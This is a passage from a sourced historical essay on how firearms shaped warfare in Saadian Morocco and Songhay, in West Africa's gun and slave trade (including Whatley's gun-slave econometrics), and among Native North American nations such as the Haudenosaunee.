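A quarrel over the succession brought Ottoman methods into Morocco. When al-Mutawakkil became sultan in 1574, his uncle Abd al-Malik fled to Constantinople, joined the Ottoman army and helped it recapture Tunis. The Ottomans lent him a small force from Algiers, and in March 1576 he entered Fez without a fight. He found the treasury empty. He built and repaired ships to increase trade instead of raising taxes, and used the proceeds to rebuild the army.

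The Moroccan army's best soldiers were outsiders. Some were Andalusians, Muslims from the former kingdom of Granada who had gone into exile in Morocco. Others were renegades, Europeans who had converted to Islam and served a Muslim ruler. The sultans preferred to put renegades in charge of artillery. Morocco also had good saltpetre, which English merchants accepted in exchange for arms.

### Alcácer Quibir, 1578

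The deposed al-Mutawakkil won the support of Sebastian, the young king of Portugal, who had wanted to conquer Morocco since childhood. EBSCO's *Battle of Ksar el-Kebir* puts Sebastian's army at about 20,000 Europeans, mostly infantry. Weapons and Warfare lists 3,000 German mercenaries, 2,000 Castilians, 1,000 Englishmen and Italians, and 6,000 Portuguese peasants among them. Al-Mutawakkil brought between 300 and 1,000 followers.

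Estimates of the Moroccan army vary more. EBSCO gives about 70,000 men, most of them tribal horsemen with lances and swords. Black Gate's *The Battle of the Three Kings, 1578, in Miniature* conservatively estimates 36,000 cavalry, 7,500 arquebusiers and 34 cannon, plus an uncounted crowd of badly equipped infantry. In both estimates, only a minority had guns, but EBSCO describes the Andalusian, renegade and Turkish matchlockmen, some of them mounted, as Abd al-Malik's most effective troops.

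Sebastian landed at Arzila in July and stayed nineteen days, which gave Abd al-Malik time to gather his forces. Moroccan historians attribute the delay to a letter in which Abd al-Malik appealed to the king's chivalry and challenged him to wait. El Fasi found no trace of it in European documents, and Black Gate attributes the delay to the time the Portuguese needed to get organised. Most of Sebastian's council then wanted to go by sea to the port of Larache. He insisted on marching inland, and his men ran out of supplies in the heat. After they crossed the river Makhazin, archers from Fez destroyed the bridge behind them.

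On 4 August the Portuguese army formed a square, with cavalry on its wings. The Moroccans formed a crescent, with infantry and artillery in the centre and horsemen at the tips. Sebastian's mercenaries charged first and broke the Moroccan left. Abd al-Malik, who was gravely ill, got out of his litter, drew his sword and rallied his men. The effort killed him, and his servants hid his death. The Moroccans slowly pushed the Christians back until they fled to the river, where the bridge was gone and many drowned. Sebastian died in the fighting and al-Mutawakkil in the river. Traditional accounts put the number of prisoners at nearly 14,000.

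Both armies had guns, so guns alone cannot explain this victory. The Moroccans had far more men, and their enemies were hungry, thirsty and badly led. But a European king could no longer count on having better weapons in Morocco. The Saadians had begun with a siege train in the 1540s and now had thousands of matchlockmen who could face German and Spanish mercenaries in open battle.

### The decision to attack Songhay

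Abd al-Malik's brother Ahmad became sultan on the battlefield and took the name al-Mansur, "the Victorious". Ransoms for Portuguese nobles made him rich, and he looked for somewhere to expand. Songhay lay beyond the Sahara on the middle Niger. Its rulers, titled askia, governed from Gao and also held the trading cities of Timbuktu and Jenne.

Al-Mansur presented the war as a way to unite Muslims and pay for holy war. *La fin de l'Empire songhay* (Abitbol, 2021) finds more practical motives. Morocco had received less West African gold since the rise of Songhay, and its southern sugar mills needed slaves. *Archers, Musketeers, and Mosquitoes* (Kaba, 2009) also links the invasion to the Saadians' commercial needs.

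Morocco's first attempts went badly. In 1584 a Moroccan force set out southwards but turned back. Abitbol says it was heading for the Senegal and that nobody knows quite why it turned back. García Gómez (1935), in *Cuando los españoles conquistaron*, reports that 20,000 men marched on Timbuktu that year and nearly all died of hunger and thirst. The next year 200 Moroccan musketeers occupied the salt mine of Taghaza, deep in the desert. The Songhay moved to another mine about 150 kilometres farther south, and the musketeers had to go home.

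When al-Mansur proposed a full invasion, his officials objected that no earlier dynasty had dared to send an army across the Sahara. He answered that merchants crossed it regularly, that Spain and the Ottomans had blocked expansion in every other direction, and that the Songhay had no gunpowder. The Moroccan chronicler al-Ifrani writes that these arguments persuaded them. But El Fasi maintains that nearly everyone at the council disapproved, partly because the victims would be Muslims, and that al-Mansur went ahead without their support.

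### Why Songhay had no guns

Songhay had traded with North Africa for generations, and its court certainly knew about firearms by 1585, when the musketeers arrived at Taghaza. No Songhay ruler had arranged to buy guns in quantity, and historians have to infer the reasons from the empire's position.

Songhay's nearest large supplier of firearms was Morocco, its enemy. When Idris Alawoma, king of Borno near Lake Chad, asked al-Mansur for firearms in 1583, al-Mansur agreed only after receiving a signed oath of allegiance. A Songhay ruler would hardly have sworn such an oath. The Portuguese tried to reach Timbuktu by the Senegal River in 1565 but did not open a route. Any buyer of muskets would also have needed regular camel-loads of imported powder.

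The askias also had little reason to pay for all this before 1591, because their usual opponents had no gunpowder armies. History Today's *Fall of Africa's Greatest Empire* criticises the askias for relying too much on cavalry. Muskets remained scarce across much of the West African savannah long afterwards. Songhay's princes had been fighting one another over the throne since 1529. A few years before the invasion, a revolt based in Timbuktu split the empire almost in two. Askia Ishaq II put it down but did not reunite the country.

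### Judar's army

Al-Mansur gave the command to Judar Pasha, a blue-eyed renegade from the village of Cuevas in the old kingdom of Granada, who had grown up in the royal household. He had led troops to collect taxes but had never fought a war. The best description of his force comes from an anonymous Spanish account of 1591, probably by a Jesuit or an unofficial Spanish agent in Morocco. García Gómez compares it with a separate list attached to it:

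| Men | Spanish account | Attached list |
|---|---|---|
| Musketeers on foot | 2,000 (half renegades, half Andalusians) | 2,000 |
| Mounted musketeers | 500 | 500 |
| Arab lancers | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Servants, camel drivers and labourers | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Christian captives | 70 | Not listed |
| Total | 5,070 | 5,600 |

Both sources give 4,000 soldiers, and historians usually say 3,000 to 4,000. More than 60 per cent had guns, a far higher proportion than at Alcácer Quibir. The army took 8,000 or 10,000 camels and 1,000 packhorses. The loads included 300 quintals of gunpowder, about 14 tonnes if these were Castilian quintals, and the same amount of lead. The light artillery consisted of four small cannon, ten little mortars for stone balls and a few other pieces, some of which travelled two to a camel.

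The army left Marrakesh on 16 October 1590 by García Gómez's dating, or on 30 October by Abitbol's, and reached the Niger around the end of February. The whole journey took 135 days, including the crossing of the Atlas Mountains and probably a month's halt in the Draa valley to load food and water. The desert crossing took forty days according to the Spanish account and sixty according to Abitbol. Military History Online's *The Battle of Tondibi* mistakenly gives 135 days for the desert alone.

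The French historian Henry de Castries thought half the men were lost on the way, while fellow historian Maurice Delafosse put the loss at two-thirds. García Gómez estimates that about 2,000 were left to fight, and Military History Online gives barely 1,500.

Castries and Delafosse also disagreed about the route. The Spanish account says the army left Timbuktu on its left, so Castries concluded that it passed west of the city and then marched another 400 kilometres along the river. Delafosse preferred the *Ta'rikh al-Sudan*, a chronicle by the seventeenth-century Timbuktu scholar al-Sa'di, in which the army reaches the river farther east, with only 210 kilometres to go. An exhausted army could more easily have covered this shorter distance in the twelve days before the battle. The Spanish writer was well informed about the army that left Marrakesh but apparently knew less about the geography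 of the Niger.

### Tondibi

Ishaq II had called up his troops very late. He met Judar at Tondibi, about 50 kilometres from Gao, on 12 or 13 March 1591. The highest estimate of Ishaq's army is 80,000 men, including 8,000 horsemen. García Gómez considers 21,000 more reasonable, with 12,000 on horseback and 9,000 on foot. Even this smaller army would have outnumbered the Moroccans about ten to one. Judar put the renegades on the right of his front line and the Andalusians on the left. He stood between them with the Christian captives and kept his cavalry and baggage behind.

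Ishaq drove a herd of cattle ahead of his men to absorb the gunfire. In the Spanish account, Judar's men opened their ranks and let the animals run through. In the *Ta'rikh al-fattash*, a chronicle from the Songhay side, the noise of the guns frightened the cattle, which turned and threw Ishaq's own army into disorder. García Gómez finds the chronicle's version more logical, but he was using a 1913 edition of a text that has since proved to be a composite. African Studies Centre Leiden's *Review of The Chronicles of Two West African Kingdoms* describes a 2025 translation that separates it into a history of Songhay by Ibn al-Mukhtar and a later work from the Caliphate of Hamdallahi. The story should therefore be treated with some caution, though in both versions Ishaq used cattle and the tactic failed.

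Songhay's front-line archers fought bravely and briefly captured a Moroccan flag. They had each tied one leg bent, as herders hobble a camel, so that they could not run away, and they shot kneeling. Matchlocks were inaccurate but effective against a crowd, and men who could not move were easy targets. The Moroccans killed many of the archers where they knelt, and the rest of the army fled with Ishaq.

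Morocco learned gunpowder warfare from Portuguese enemies, Ottoman employers and Spanish exiles, and it had no great advantage in weapons over any of them. But with the same guns, its army took only a day to defeat a Songhay army at least ten times its size.

### Fighting on from the south

Firearms gave the Moroccans much less of an advantage after Songhay's leaders stopped offering battle. Ishaq had ordered the boats away from Gao, and Judar, who had brought none, could not cross the Niger to follow him. Disease killed 400 of Judar's men at Gao within weeks, so he moved to Timbuktu. Ishaq offered 100,000 pieces of gold, 1,000 slaves and a yearly tribute if the invaders would leave. Judar thought the terms worth considering and sent them to Marrakesh. Al-Mansur was furious and replaced Judar with another pasha, Mahmud ben Zarqun.

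Mahmud built boats and had others carried in pieces from the Draa. He beat Ishaq again in October 1591, and Ishaq died in exile the next year. Mahmud also trapped and killed Ishaq's successor, but another askia, Nuh, held out in Dendi, the southern part of the empire. Nuh's men had learned from their defeats to avoid pitched battles, so they laid ambushes with help from the neighbouring kingdom of Kebbi. The resistance killed Mahmud in one of these ambushes in 1594.

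The Songhay had taken about three years to find a way of fighting musketeers without muskets, but this did not win back the empire. The next pasha defeated Nuh and captured some of his people, and Nuh's brothers deposed him in 1599. Yet as late as 1612, a Moroccan commander refused to fight a Songhay army. *Timbuktu and the Songhay Empire* (1999) dates the effective end of the resistance to 1613, while Abitbol writes that the two sides made peace only in 1630. Dendi stayed independent until the early nineteenth century. Around Jenne, some Bambara clans who specialised in war quickly learned the Moroccans' methods, and the invaders had to accept what Abitbol calls purely verbal obedience.

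### Gold and the Arma

Judar's soldiers had expected treasure at Gao but found rice, butter, honey and a few carpets. He wrote that the askia's palace was worse than the house of the head of the donkey caravans in Marrakesh. In August 1594 an Englishman named Madoc saw thirty mules enter Marrakesh with what was supposed to be gold. Castries believed it came from the goldfields. Delafosse objected that the mines were far away, and that Mahmud had sent only 100,000 pieces of gold, which he had confiscated from the leading citizens of Timbuktu. At roughly four and a half grams each, these would have weighed about 450 kilograms, a load for four or five mules. Al-Mansur had fought for three more years to get the sum Ishaq had offered him in 1591, and he did not get the tribute Ishaq had offered with it. According to El Fasi, he made more from ransoming the prisoners taken at Alcácer Quibir than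 from the conquest of Songhay.

According to the Spanish account of 1591, some people expected the expedition to ruin al-Mansur. They thought he would lose his best musketeers to war and disease and have to keep sending men to forts he could barely reach. He was not ruined, and Morocco was still prosperous when he died in 1603. But his sons and grandsons then fought over the throne for half a century and had few troops to spare for the Niger.

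The Moroccans held thirteen garrisons along the river and controlled the country on either side only intermittently. They left local government much as the askias had arranged it. From 1599 al-Mansur brought the Christian-born soldiers home and sent settlers from southern Morocco. Abitbol therefore rejects the popular idea, which García Gómez had found very attractive, that the garrisons' descendants were Spaniards who were barely Muslim.

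Historians disagree about when Marrakesh lost control. García Gómez dates the end of its real authority to 1612 but records a last reinforcement of 400 men in 1618 and a last appointment in 1632. Abitbol says both appointments and reinforcements ended in 1618. After that the soldiers chose their own pashas. Among their descendants, the Arma, the office rotated between military divisions, and any of the army's leading men could force a pasha to resign. Timbuktu had 145 pashas between 1646 and 1825.

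The Arma became a local ruling class and held a monopoly on making shoes in Timbuktu. In 1737 Tuareg nomads killed 300 to 350 Arma, including the pasha, in one battle. In 1771 the Arma agreed to pay the Tuareg in horses and gold dust. Tuareg chiefs still came to Timbuktu for the pasha's formal recognition, and the Arma kept their offices until the Fulbe of Macina conquered the city around 1826.

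## West African states, imported muskets and the slave trade

Moroccan soldiers brought guns across the desert to the Niger. Peoples nearer the Atlantic bought guns from European ships, but most bought few until late in the seventeenth century. Sales then rose steeply. By the second half of the eighteenth century, West Africa was importing around 300,000 guns a year and paying for most of them with captives, whom the ships carried to the Americas. Historians disagree about how far the guns caused the wars and raids in which these people were captured.

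### The wait for the flintlock

Portuguese ships had traded along this coast since the fifteenth century but supplied few firearms. Some Portuguese arquebusiers marched with the armies of the king of Benin, in what is now southern Nigeria, in the sixteenth century, but the king's own men had no guns. Catholic rules against arming non-Christians held back some sales. The matchlock was also a poor weapon for much of the region. *Was There a Military Revolution in Africa?* (Thornton, 2023) notes that it was difficult to use and worked badly in rainy climates. African armies made little use of guns before about 1680, when flintlocks, which needed no burning cord, began to arrive.

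Climate cannot be the whole explanation. The Gold Coast, now the coast of Ghana, is rainy, yet its people were among the earliest buyers of guns. The Dutch writer Pieter de Marees reported in 1602 that they were buying many guns and learning to handle them very well, and a Dutch report of 1658 mentions thousands in use. People in the drier savannah to the north adopted guns much more slowly. The Gold Coast had European traders close by, including the Dutch, who as Protestants ignored the Catholic rules and were the first to sell guns in large numbers.

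The price of guns in captives also fell sharply. Richards (1980), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century*, used the records of the Dutch West India Company and a Birmingham gunmaker to show that slave prices trebled between 1680 and 1720 while gun prices dropped steeply. In 1682 a male slave cost two Dutch long muskets. Rates of 24 to 32 guns for one slave appear only after 1700. The records do not give the types of gun, so cheaper models may account for part of the change. Even so, a ruler could now arm a hundred men by selling five captives instead of fifty.

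### Counting guns and powder

Nobody kept a full count of the guns imported into West Africa. Inikori built the best-known estimate from English trade figures in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807* (1977). Warren Whatley's *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (2017) collects several other estimates.

| Period | Guns a year | Coverage | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
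| 1680–85 | 2,615 | Shipments of England's Royal African Company | K. G. Davies, cited by Whatley |
| 1680s | 20,000 | African imports | David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings, cited by Whatley |
| By 1730 | 180,000 | Gold Coast and the neighbouring Slave Coast only | Richards |
| 1750–1807 | 283,000 to 394,000 | West Africa, without the Congo–Loango coast, which took about 50,000 more | Inikori |
| 1780s | 200,000 | African imports | Eltis and Jennings, cited by Whatley |

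These estimates do not fit together well. Richards estimates that two stretches of coast imported almost as many guns in 1730 as Eltis and Jennings estimate for the whole trade fifty years later. Inikori's total includes what he calls a very conservative guess that English gunsmiths outside Birmingham made at least 50,000 guns a year for West Africa. Richards thinks Inikori's English share of 45 per cent is too low, because merchants also shipped English guns through ports on the Continent. Imports probably grew at least tenfold in a century, but the level at any one date is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

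Gunpowder is easier to trace than guns because British customs clerks recorded it by weight. British ships took 54,000 pounds of powder to Africa in 1698 and about six times as much in 1750. In the thirty years before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, they averaged a million pounds a year. Africa received at least 58 million pounds between 1698 and 1807, about an eighth of all the powder made in Britain. If the British sold 200,000 guns a year towards the end of this period, and each lasted five years, there was about one pound of British powder a year for each gun, enough for perhaps sixty shots across war, hunting and ceremonial salutes.

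African smiths repaired guns, but Whatley found no evidence that anyone in West Africa made them in the eighteenth century. In 1796 the Scottish traveller Mungo Park saw Moors making poor gunpowder on the edge of the desert. West African states therefore bought guns in large numbers, and some rebuilt their armies around them.

### The Gold Coast

Before Gold Coast armies adopted muskets, their best soldiers fought hand to hand with swords and shields. Men of lower rank stood behind and beside them and shot arrows, often poisoned, high into the air so that they dropped on the enemy. This suited the forest, where armies marched along paths in very long files and had to form up many ranks deep on a small battlefield. A musketeer could not shoot over the men in front of him, so he had to go to the front himself. There he had an advantage over an archer, because the enemy could not dodge a bullet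 or stop it with a shield.

Musketeers gradually came to dominate the battlefield. In the early eighteenth century the state of Akwamu could raise 12,000 of them. The historian Ray Kea argues that after 1680 masses of less skilled men replaced small bodies of expert swordsmen, and that bigger battles produced more captives to sell. Thornton finds this plausible but hard to document, because Europeans in the coastal forts recorded wars but rarely saw one. Kea attributes the new peasant armies more to social changes than to guns.

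The few surviving descriptions of battle show nothing like European drill. Johannes Rask, who lived on the coast from 1708 to 1713, wrote that soldiers went into battle in units of several hundred, crawled quickly through the grass and fired without aiming when they felt close enough. Ludewig Römer, writing around mid-century, described men leaping and dancing in front of the enemy to tempt him to shoot and miss. These fights could last for hours. Once the soldiers ran out of paper cartridges and turned to loose powder, their barrels became so dirty that the guns went off without firing the ball.

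Guns helped some states grow. Several Akan-speaking clans formed the Asante confederation to protect themselves from Denkyira, a stronger state that traded gold and captives for guns. In 1701 they defeated Denkyira after getting their own guns and cutting off its supply. By 1750 Asante claimed most of what is now Ghana.

### Dahomey and the horsemen of Oyo

Dahomey, farther east, lay in open country in a gap in the forest. Close ranks of musketeers would have been more practical there than in the forest, and they might have helped against the armies of horsemen that the inland empire of Oyo regularly sent south.

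King Agaja of Dahomey conquered the coastal kingdom of Allada in 1724. He wrote to the king of England that he and his predecessors were great admirers of firearms and had almost given up bows and arrows. At about the same time, a French visitor to neighbouring Whydah described a battle that began with musket shots, continued with arrows and javelins and ended with sabres and knives. Soldiers at one of Agaja's parades still carried shields along with their muskets and swords. The shields later disappeared from such parades, and the musket became the only missile weapon of Dahomey and its neighbours.

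None of this stopped Oyo's cavalry. Agaja usually hid in the woods until the rains forced the horsemen to leave. He also employed a Frenchman named Galliot, who had left the French post at Whydah and showed Agaja's men how to dig entrenchments. Thornton sees little specifically European in this advice. Guns helped little more against other enemies. The defeated royal families of Allada and Whydah held out in the coastal lagoons, where they had better boats. Under Agaja's successor Tegbesu, wars in the Mahi hills became sieges of fortified caves, and Dahomey lost some of them disastrously.

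### The savannah

In the grasslands between the forest and the Sahara, cavalry had dominated war for centuries, and muskets changed little. European infantry had needed pikes and guns to stop armoured horsemen who charged into their ranks. West African horsemen wore no armour and fought from a distance with javelins or arrows, usually charging into close combat only when they had already won. Muskets' ability to pierce armour was therefore of little use, and they were slower to fire than bows and too inaccurate to hit scattered riders.

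Thornton gives these reasons for the savannah's slow adoption of guns, but his earlier work, which Whatley quotes, also points to a shortage of them. The rulers of Futa Jallon, a state founded in the highlands of Guinea in the 1720s, sold captives for guns and powder whenever they could, and were eager for cannon too. Yet short supply still kept guns rare there in 1794, while nearly all the soldiers of the neighbouring Susu, who had better access to the coast, carried them.

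### Angola and the unused formations

African states imported hundreds of thousands of muskets, but most bought few cannon or bayonets and did not adopt close-order drill. States in Angola had many chances to see such drill, because Portugal founded a colony there in 1575 and its officers led armies against African kingdoms for more than two centuries.

Luís Mendes de Vasconcelos, who became governor of Angola in 1617, had published a treatise on the art of war full of geometrical formations. When he tried to use them there, the local commanders refused, loosened the formations and went back to the tactics that Portuguese forces had used since 1575. He still conquered much of the kingdom of Ndongo because he hired the Imbangala, bands of mercenaries who seized boys, trained them as fighters and terrified their enemies with a reputation for cannibalism. But some of the Imbangala were soon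 plundering Portugal's own vassals, and in 1622–23 the kingdom of Kongo routed the next governor's army, which also included Imbangala.

The Portuguese kept one dense formation, a tight square of their own soldiers at the centre. These soldiers, many of them born in the colony, used swords and muskets, while African allies fought around them. The square failed at Ngoleme in 1643, where Queen Njinga's army inflicted very heavy losses. It held against Kongo at Mbwila in 1665, and Portugal won.

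During the eighteenth century, muskets increasingly replaced bows in Angola, both in the Portuguese colony's forces and among their African opponents. Elias Silva Corrêa, who wrote a history of the colony's wars from the 1770s to the 1790s, described African soldiers who ran, turned, crouched, fired and moved on before anyone could aim at them. Cannon and volleys were of little use against men so spread out. The colony's regular troops knew how to fire volleys but never did so in battle, and they copied their opponents' way of moving. Silva Corrêa thought that 200 cavalry could have won complete victories, but horses died so quickly in Angola that the Portuguese could seldom put more than twenty in the field.

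African commanders could also concentrate their fire. Paulo Pinheiro de Lacerda, who fought north of the colony in the 1790s, saw deep columns, fifteen or twenty men across, that kept up continuous fire. He compared this to a European parade exercise in which the ranks shoot one after another. Thornton suggests that this method served the same purpose as the countermarch. These soldiers still carried swords and shields for close fighting, so they had little need for bayonets.

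Troops with this training eventually fought one of Europe's best armies in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where many of the enslaved people who rebelled in 1791 came from Kongo and the region of Dahomey. Their bands used the loose tactics of their homelands, while other rebels formed regiments on the European model. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to retake the colony, including veterans of France's earlier war on the Rhine. The bands ambushed it from woods and ravines, and one band leader routed a force of elite grenadiers. The French gave up and the colony became independent as Haiti. It is hard to judge how much the tactics contributed, because yellow fever killed more of the French than the fighting did. The rebels also lacked artillery and repeatedly failed to storm the coastal towns.

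### Four versions of the gun-slave hypothesis

The British campaigner Thomas Clarkson maintained that the slave trade caused Africa's wars. Many historians have since argued that imported guns were the link between the two. Whatley separates four claims that are often run together:

1. Guns for slaves in exchange: people who sold captives especially wanted guns as payment, which suggests that guns were useful in their business.
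2. Guns for slaves in production: guns made it easier to capture people and march them to the coast, so more guns led to more captives.
3. Slaves for guns: African rulers fought wars for their own political reasons, sold the prisoners and bought guns with the proceeds.
4. The gun-slave cycle: imported guns produced captives, whose sale bought more guns. A people that stayed out of the trade could not defend itself, so it had to raid or be raided.

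To test these claims, Whatley assembled yearly figures for the British trade from 1699 to 1807, covering the number of captives taken aboard British ships, the value of the goods exchanged for them and the value of the gunpowder sent to Africa. Whatley uses gunpowder as a proxy for guns because the customs records do not list guns separately. Gunpowder is also more uniform than guns and does not keep for long in the tropics, so one year's shipments are a fair measure of how much people could shoot that year.

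Powder shipments and slave exports both increased greatly over the century, and two rising series will look related even if neither affects the other. Whatley therefore used a vector error-correction model, which estimates the long-run relationship among the three series and then how each changed after a year in which one had departed from that relationship. If guns helped to produce captives, an unusually large shipment of powder should come before a rise in slave exports, since wars and marches to the coast take time.

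In the 2017 version of the study, when gunpowder was 10 per cent above its expected level, British slave exports rose by about 1.5 per cent the next year. If powder had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about one time in twenty. The estimate gives more weight to powder in years when Britain dominated the ports it used, because British powder could also help to capture people whom the French or Portuguese then bought. Without this adjustment, the effect is slightly smaller, and chance would produce it about one time in five.

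The link in the other direction is firmer. Growth in slave exports led to faster growth in powder shipments for the next two or three years. Whatley combines the two links into a cycle and writes that 1 per cent more powder raised slave exports by an average of 50 per cent over five years. This must be a slip, since the study's graphs and regressions imply a rise of 0.4 or 0.5 per cent. Ten per cent more powder would then mean 4 or 5 per cent more captives, which is still a large effect in a trade of this size. Whatley's published 2018 article reports the same three main results, and the data and code are public.

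### Placebos and spare powder mills

Extra powder might have come before extra captives only because any increase in trade did. Whatley checked this by running the model again with seventeen other imports, including salt, tobacco and beads, in place of powder. A harmless commodity should not predict more captives. Whatley concludes that the powder result survives these placebo tests, but glass and miscellaneous manufactures also predict more captives, both with greater statistical confidence than powder. One group of textiles does so more weakly. Wrought iron also predicts more captives, but it is a poor placebo because the category may include guns. Glass was not used to capture people, so part of the powder effect may come from general changes in the volume of trade.

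Traders may also have shipped more powder in years when they already expected to buy more captives. Whatley therefore looked for changes in powder exports that began in Britain. Powder makers expanded in wartime to supply the government. When peace came, government orders collapsed, leaving the makers with spare capacity to produce cheap powder for Africa. Whatley measured this capacity by how far military spending had fallen below its last peak, and used it as an instrument to isolate the part of the powder trade that African events did not cause. He estimated that a 10 per cent increase in powder exports raised slave exports by nearly 2 per cent the next year.

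The instrument has two weaknesses. Peace also released ships and sailors and made the Atlantic safer, which would have increased slave exports even if powder had no effect. Whatley controls for the value of the cargo, which removes some of this problem but probably not all. Spare capacity is a rather weak predictor of powder exports. Economists generally look for a value of at least 10 on the usual measure of an instrument's strength, but here it is about 7, or 4 with the adjustment for British dominance.

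### Wars with causes of their own

In the older version of the gun-slave cycle, European companies armed rulers who agreed to supply captives and refused to arm those who would not. Thornton finds no evidence of this in the companies' extensive records, and little sign that African rulers hesitated to sell. This is a good reason to reject the idea of a European plot, but a much weaker objection to Whatley's version, which requires no plot. In that version, traders sold guns to anyone who could pay because their competitors would have done so if they had not, and every sale gave the buyer's neighbours a reason to arm.

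Thornton has also argued that African armies grew for reasons internal to African societies, and that the demand for guns followed. People at the time disagreed along similar lines. In 1730 the head of the Dutch forts on the Gold Coast blamed European guns for terrible wars among the local kings, who sold their prisoners at ever higher prices. Osei Bonsu, a later king of Asante, told a British visitor that he did not make war to catch slaves "like a thief", though he kept the people of any king he defeated. The historian Werner Peukert found that many of Dahomey's campaigns took few captives or ended in heavy losses. He concluded that they were more than slave raids, but unsuccessful raids would also have taken few captives.

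Whatley's figures do not show which of these views is right, because they record shipments, not motives. A king who attacked a neighbour over unpaid tribute could take more prisoners with more powder, just as a kidnapper could. The figures do make it unlikely that guns and slaves increased together over the century by coincidence, and give some support to the claim that powder helped to produce captives. Because they combine the whole British trade, they cannot show whether a cycle operated in any particular place.

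British traders led the growth of slave exports from the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria. Its main port, Bonny, was at the centre of one of West Africa's largest gun-importing areas but did not rule a large empire. According to Inikori, the guns passed through Bonny to the Aro, inland traders whom other peoples feared for their military power and their oracle. From about 1740 the Aro pushed by force into the densely settled Igbo country, and slave exports climbed. Whatley sees this as a likely gun-slave cycle. The historian David Northrup disagreed because the region had no wars between states. He thought most of the guns went to ordinary people for hunting, self-defence and funerals. Slave sellers may well have passed some guns on to hunters and farmers, but if those uses had been the main ones, people who sold ivory and food to the ships should have wanted guns just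 as much. Inikori found that ivory sellers wanted them far less than slave sellers did, and that food sellers showed no special demand for them.

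## Native North American nations and their reliance on European powder and smiths

Native North Americans, like the states of the West African coast, bought guns and powder from Europeans because they could make neither. In most places they traded furs and hides for them, but in the Southeast they traded captives, as the West African states did. In *Thundersticks*, Silverman (2016) follows a "gun frontier" across the continent from the early 1600s to the late 1800s. The first nation in a region to get muskets in quantity used them to raid its neighbours for captives, hunting grounds and goods. The neighbours then looked for their own suppliers. Once they had enough guns to make raiding them dangerous, the raiders attacked people farther away who still had only bows.

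### Why the Mohawks wanted flintlocks

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a league of five nations in what is now upstate New York. The Mohawks, the easternmost of the five, first faced firearms in 1609. History Matters describes how Samuel de Champlain, the founder of Quebec, and nine French soldiers joined a Native war party that fought about 200 Mohawks beside what is now Lake Champlain. The Mohawks could not easily get guns of their own. According to Kathleen DuVal's *Native Nations* (2024), excerpted in Literary Hub's *Indigenous Agency*, the French preferred not to give guns even to their allies, so Mohawk raiders seldom captured any.

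Dutch traders had settled near present-day Albany by 1614. When Harmen van den Bogaert, an envoy from their post, walked through Mohawk and Oneida country in the winter of 1634–35, villagers followed him and shouted at him to shoot. Guns soon became familiar to the Mohawks. Isaac Jogues, a French Jesuit whom they held captive in 1642–43, reported that they had 300 guns for 700 or 800 fighting men and used them skilfully.

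*Iroquoia*, a history of Haudenosaunee life, gives the prices that the Dutch and the Mohawks paid for guns. A plain musket cost the Dutch about 3 guilders, and a "firelock", which made its own spark, about 12. Mohawks gave two or three beaver pelts for the musket and about twenty for the firelock. The musket's price suggests it was a matchlock, which was fired with a burning cord. If so, Mohawks paid roughly seven to ten times as much for a gun that didn't need one. A good hunter could afford a firelock. Van den Bogaert's guide had 120 pelts from beavers he had caught himself, enough for six.

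Flintlocks suited ambushes, in which a man might have to lie hidden for hours and then fire at once. A matchlock's burning cord smelled and went out easily, as Book and Sword's *Two Battles Among the Piikani* (2026) notes. A man could also fire a flintlock lying down behind cover, whereas an archer usually had to rise to draw a long bow. *Thundersticks*, as excerpted in Friedemann's *A book review of “Thundersticks”*, adds that bullets passed through grass and thickets that would have deflected an arrow.

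Haudenosaunee attackers usually fired one or two volleys and then rushed in with hatchets and clubs, so slow loading did not matter much. The poor accuracy that the Graz tests found at 100 metres did not matter much either, because the victims were often very close. Native men had also learned from childhood to aim at a single animal or enemy, which Malone considers an important reason for their good marksmanship. By the 1660s Dutch gunsmiths were making muskets for Native customers that weighed about 7.5 pounds, while some European guns weighed 16. The Mohawks had chosen the flintlock about half a century before it became the standard gun of the French infantry.

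### The Haudenosaunee lead, from the late 1630s to 1663

Smallpox reduced the Mohawks from about 7,740 people to 2,835 in 1634. Haudenosaunee families traditionally adopted captives to replace their dead, so deaths on this scale gave them a reason to raid. Warriors also wanted furs to trade. From the late 1630s, bands of 10 to 50 men hid beside the St Lawrence and Ottawa rivers and shot at canoes travelling between the French posts and the Hurons, a large confederacy to the north-west.

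The Hurons had fewer guns than the Haudenosaunee. On Jesuit advice they rebuilt some villages with straight walls and corner towers, from which a few gunmen could fire along the walls, much as defenders did from Italian bastions. Haudenosaunee armies of up to 1,000 men still broke up the Huron confederacy in 1648–49, the Petuns in 1650 and the Neutrals in 1651, and then attacked the Eries.

Jesuits who lived among the Hurons blamed Dutch guns for the disaster. They were close witnesses, but they also wanted France to protect their converts. Silverman agrees that guns were critical, mainly because years of ambushes had made the Hurons afraid to leave their villages to grow food. The Hurons had also suffered from epidemics. The Eries had no guns but could shoot eight or ten poisoned arrows while a musketeer reloaded, so the Haudenosaunee relied on wooden shields as well as guns when they attacked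 them. They carried canoes over their heads to the foot of the Eries' walls, then climbed the canoes like ladders.

Meanwhile, the Susquehannocks to the south bought guns from Swedish, Dutch and English traders, and in 1663 they drove off an attack by the Senecas, the westernmost Haudenosaunee nation. That December the Sokokis of the Connecticut valley held their fort against another Haudenosaunee army, which lost a hundred men or more. By then the Haudenosaunee had lost the advantage in firearms that they had held for about twenty-five years.

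DuVal writes that late in the century every Haudenosaunee warrior still had a musket, while his enemies were lucky to have one for every two men. This is hard to reconcile with Silverman's account of neighbours who had caught up, but those neighbours may not have needed as many guns. Even with half as many, defenders firing from behind a palisade could make attackers lose more men than they gained in captives.

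The Haudenosaunee looked for weaker targets. In 1680 they and their Miami allies took about 800 captives from a town in the Illinois country, but the French were soon supplying nations around the western Great Lakes with 700 to 1,000 guns a year. French armies also burned Haudenosaunee crops and villages, and by 1701 the league had turned to diplomacy.

### Slave raiders in the Southeast

Some of the Eries who escaped the Haudenosaunee became raiders themselves. Silverman identifies them with the 700 strangers who appeared at the falls of the James River in Virginia in 1656. The colonists attacked them, lost, and by 1658 had opened an arms trade with "friendly Indians". From 1659 the newcomers, whom the English came to call Westos, raided the Spanish missions on the Georgia coast and sold their captives to English planters. The people of the missions had few guns because the Spanish crown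 invested little in Florida.

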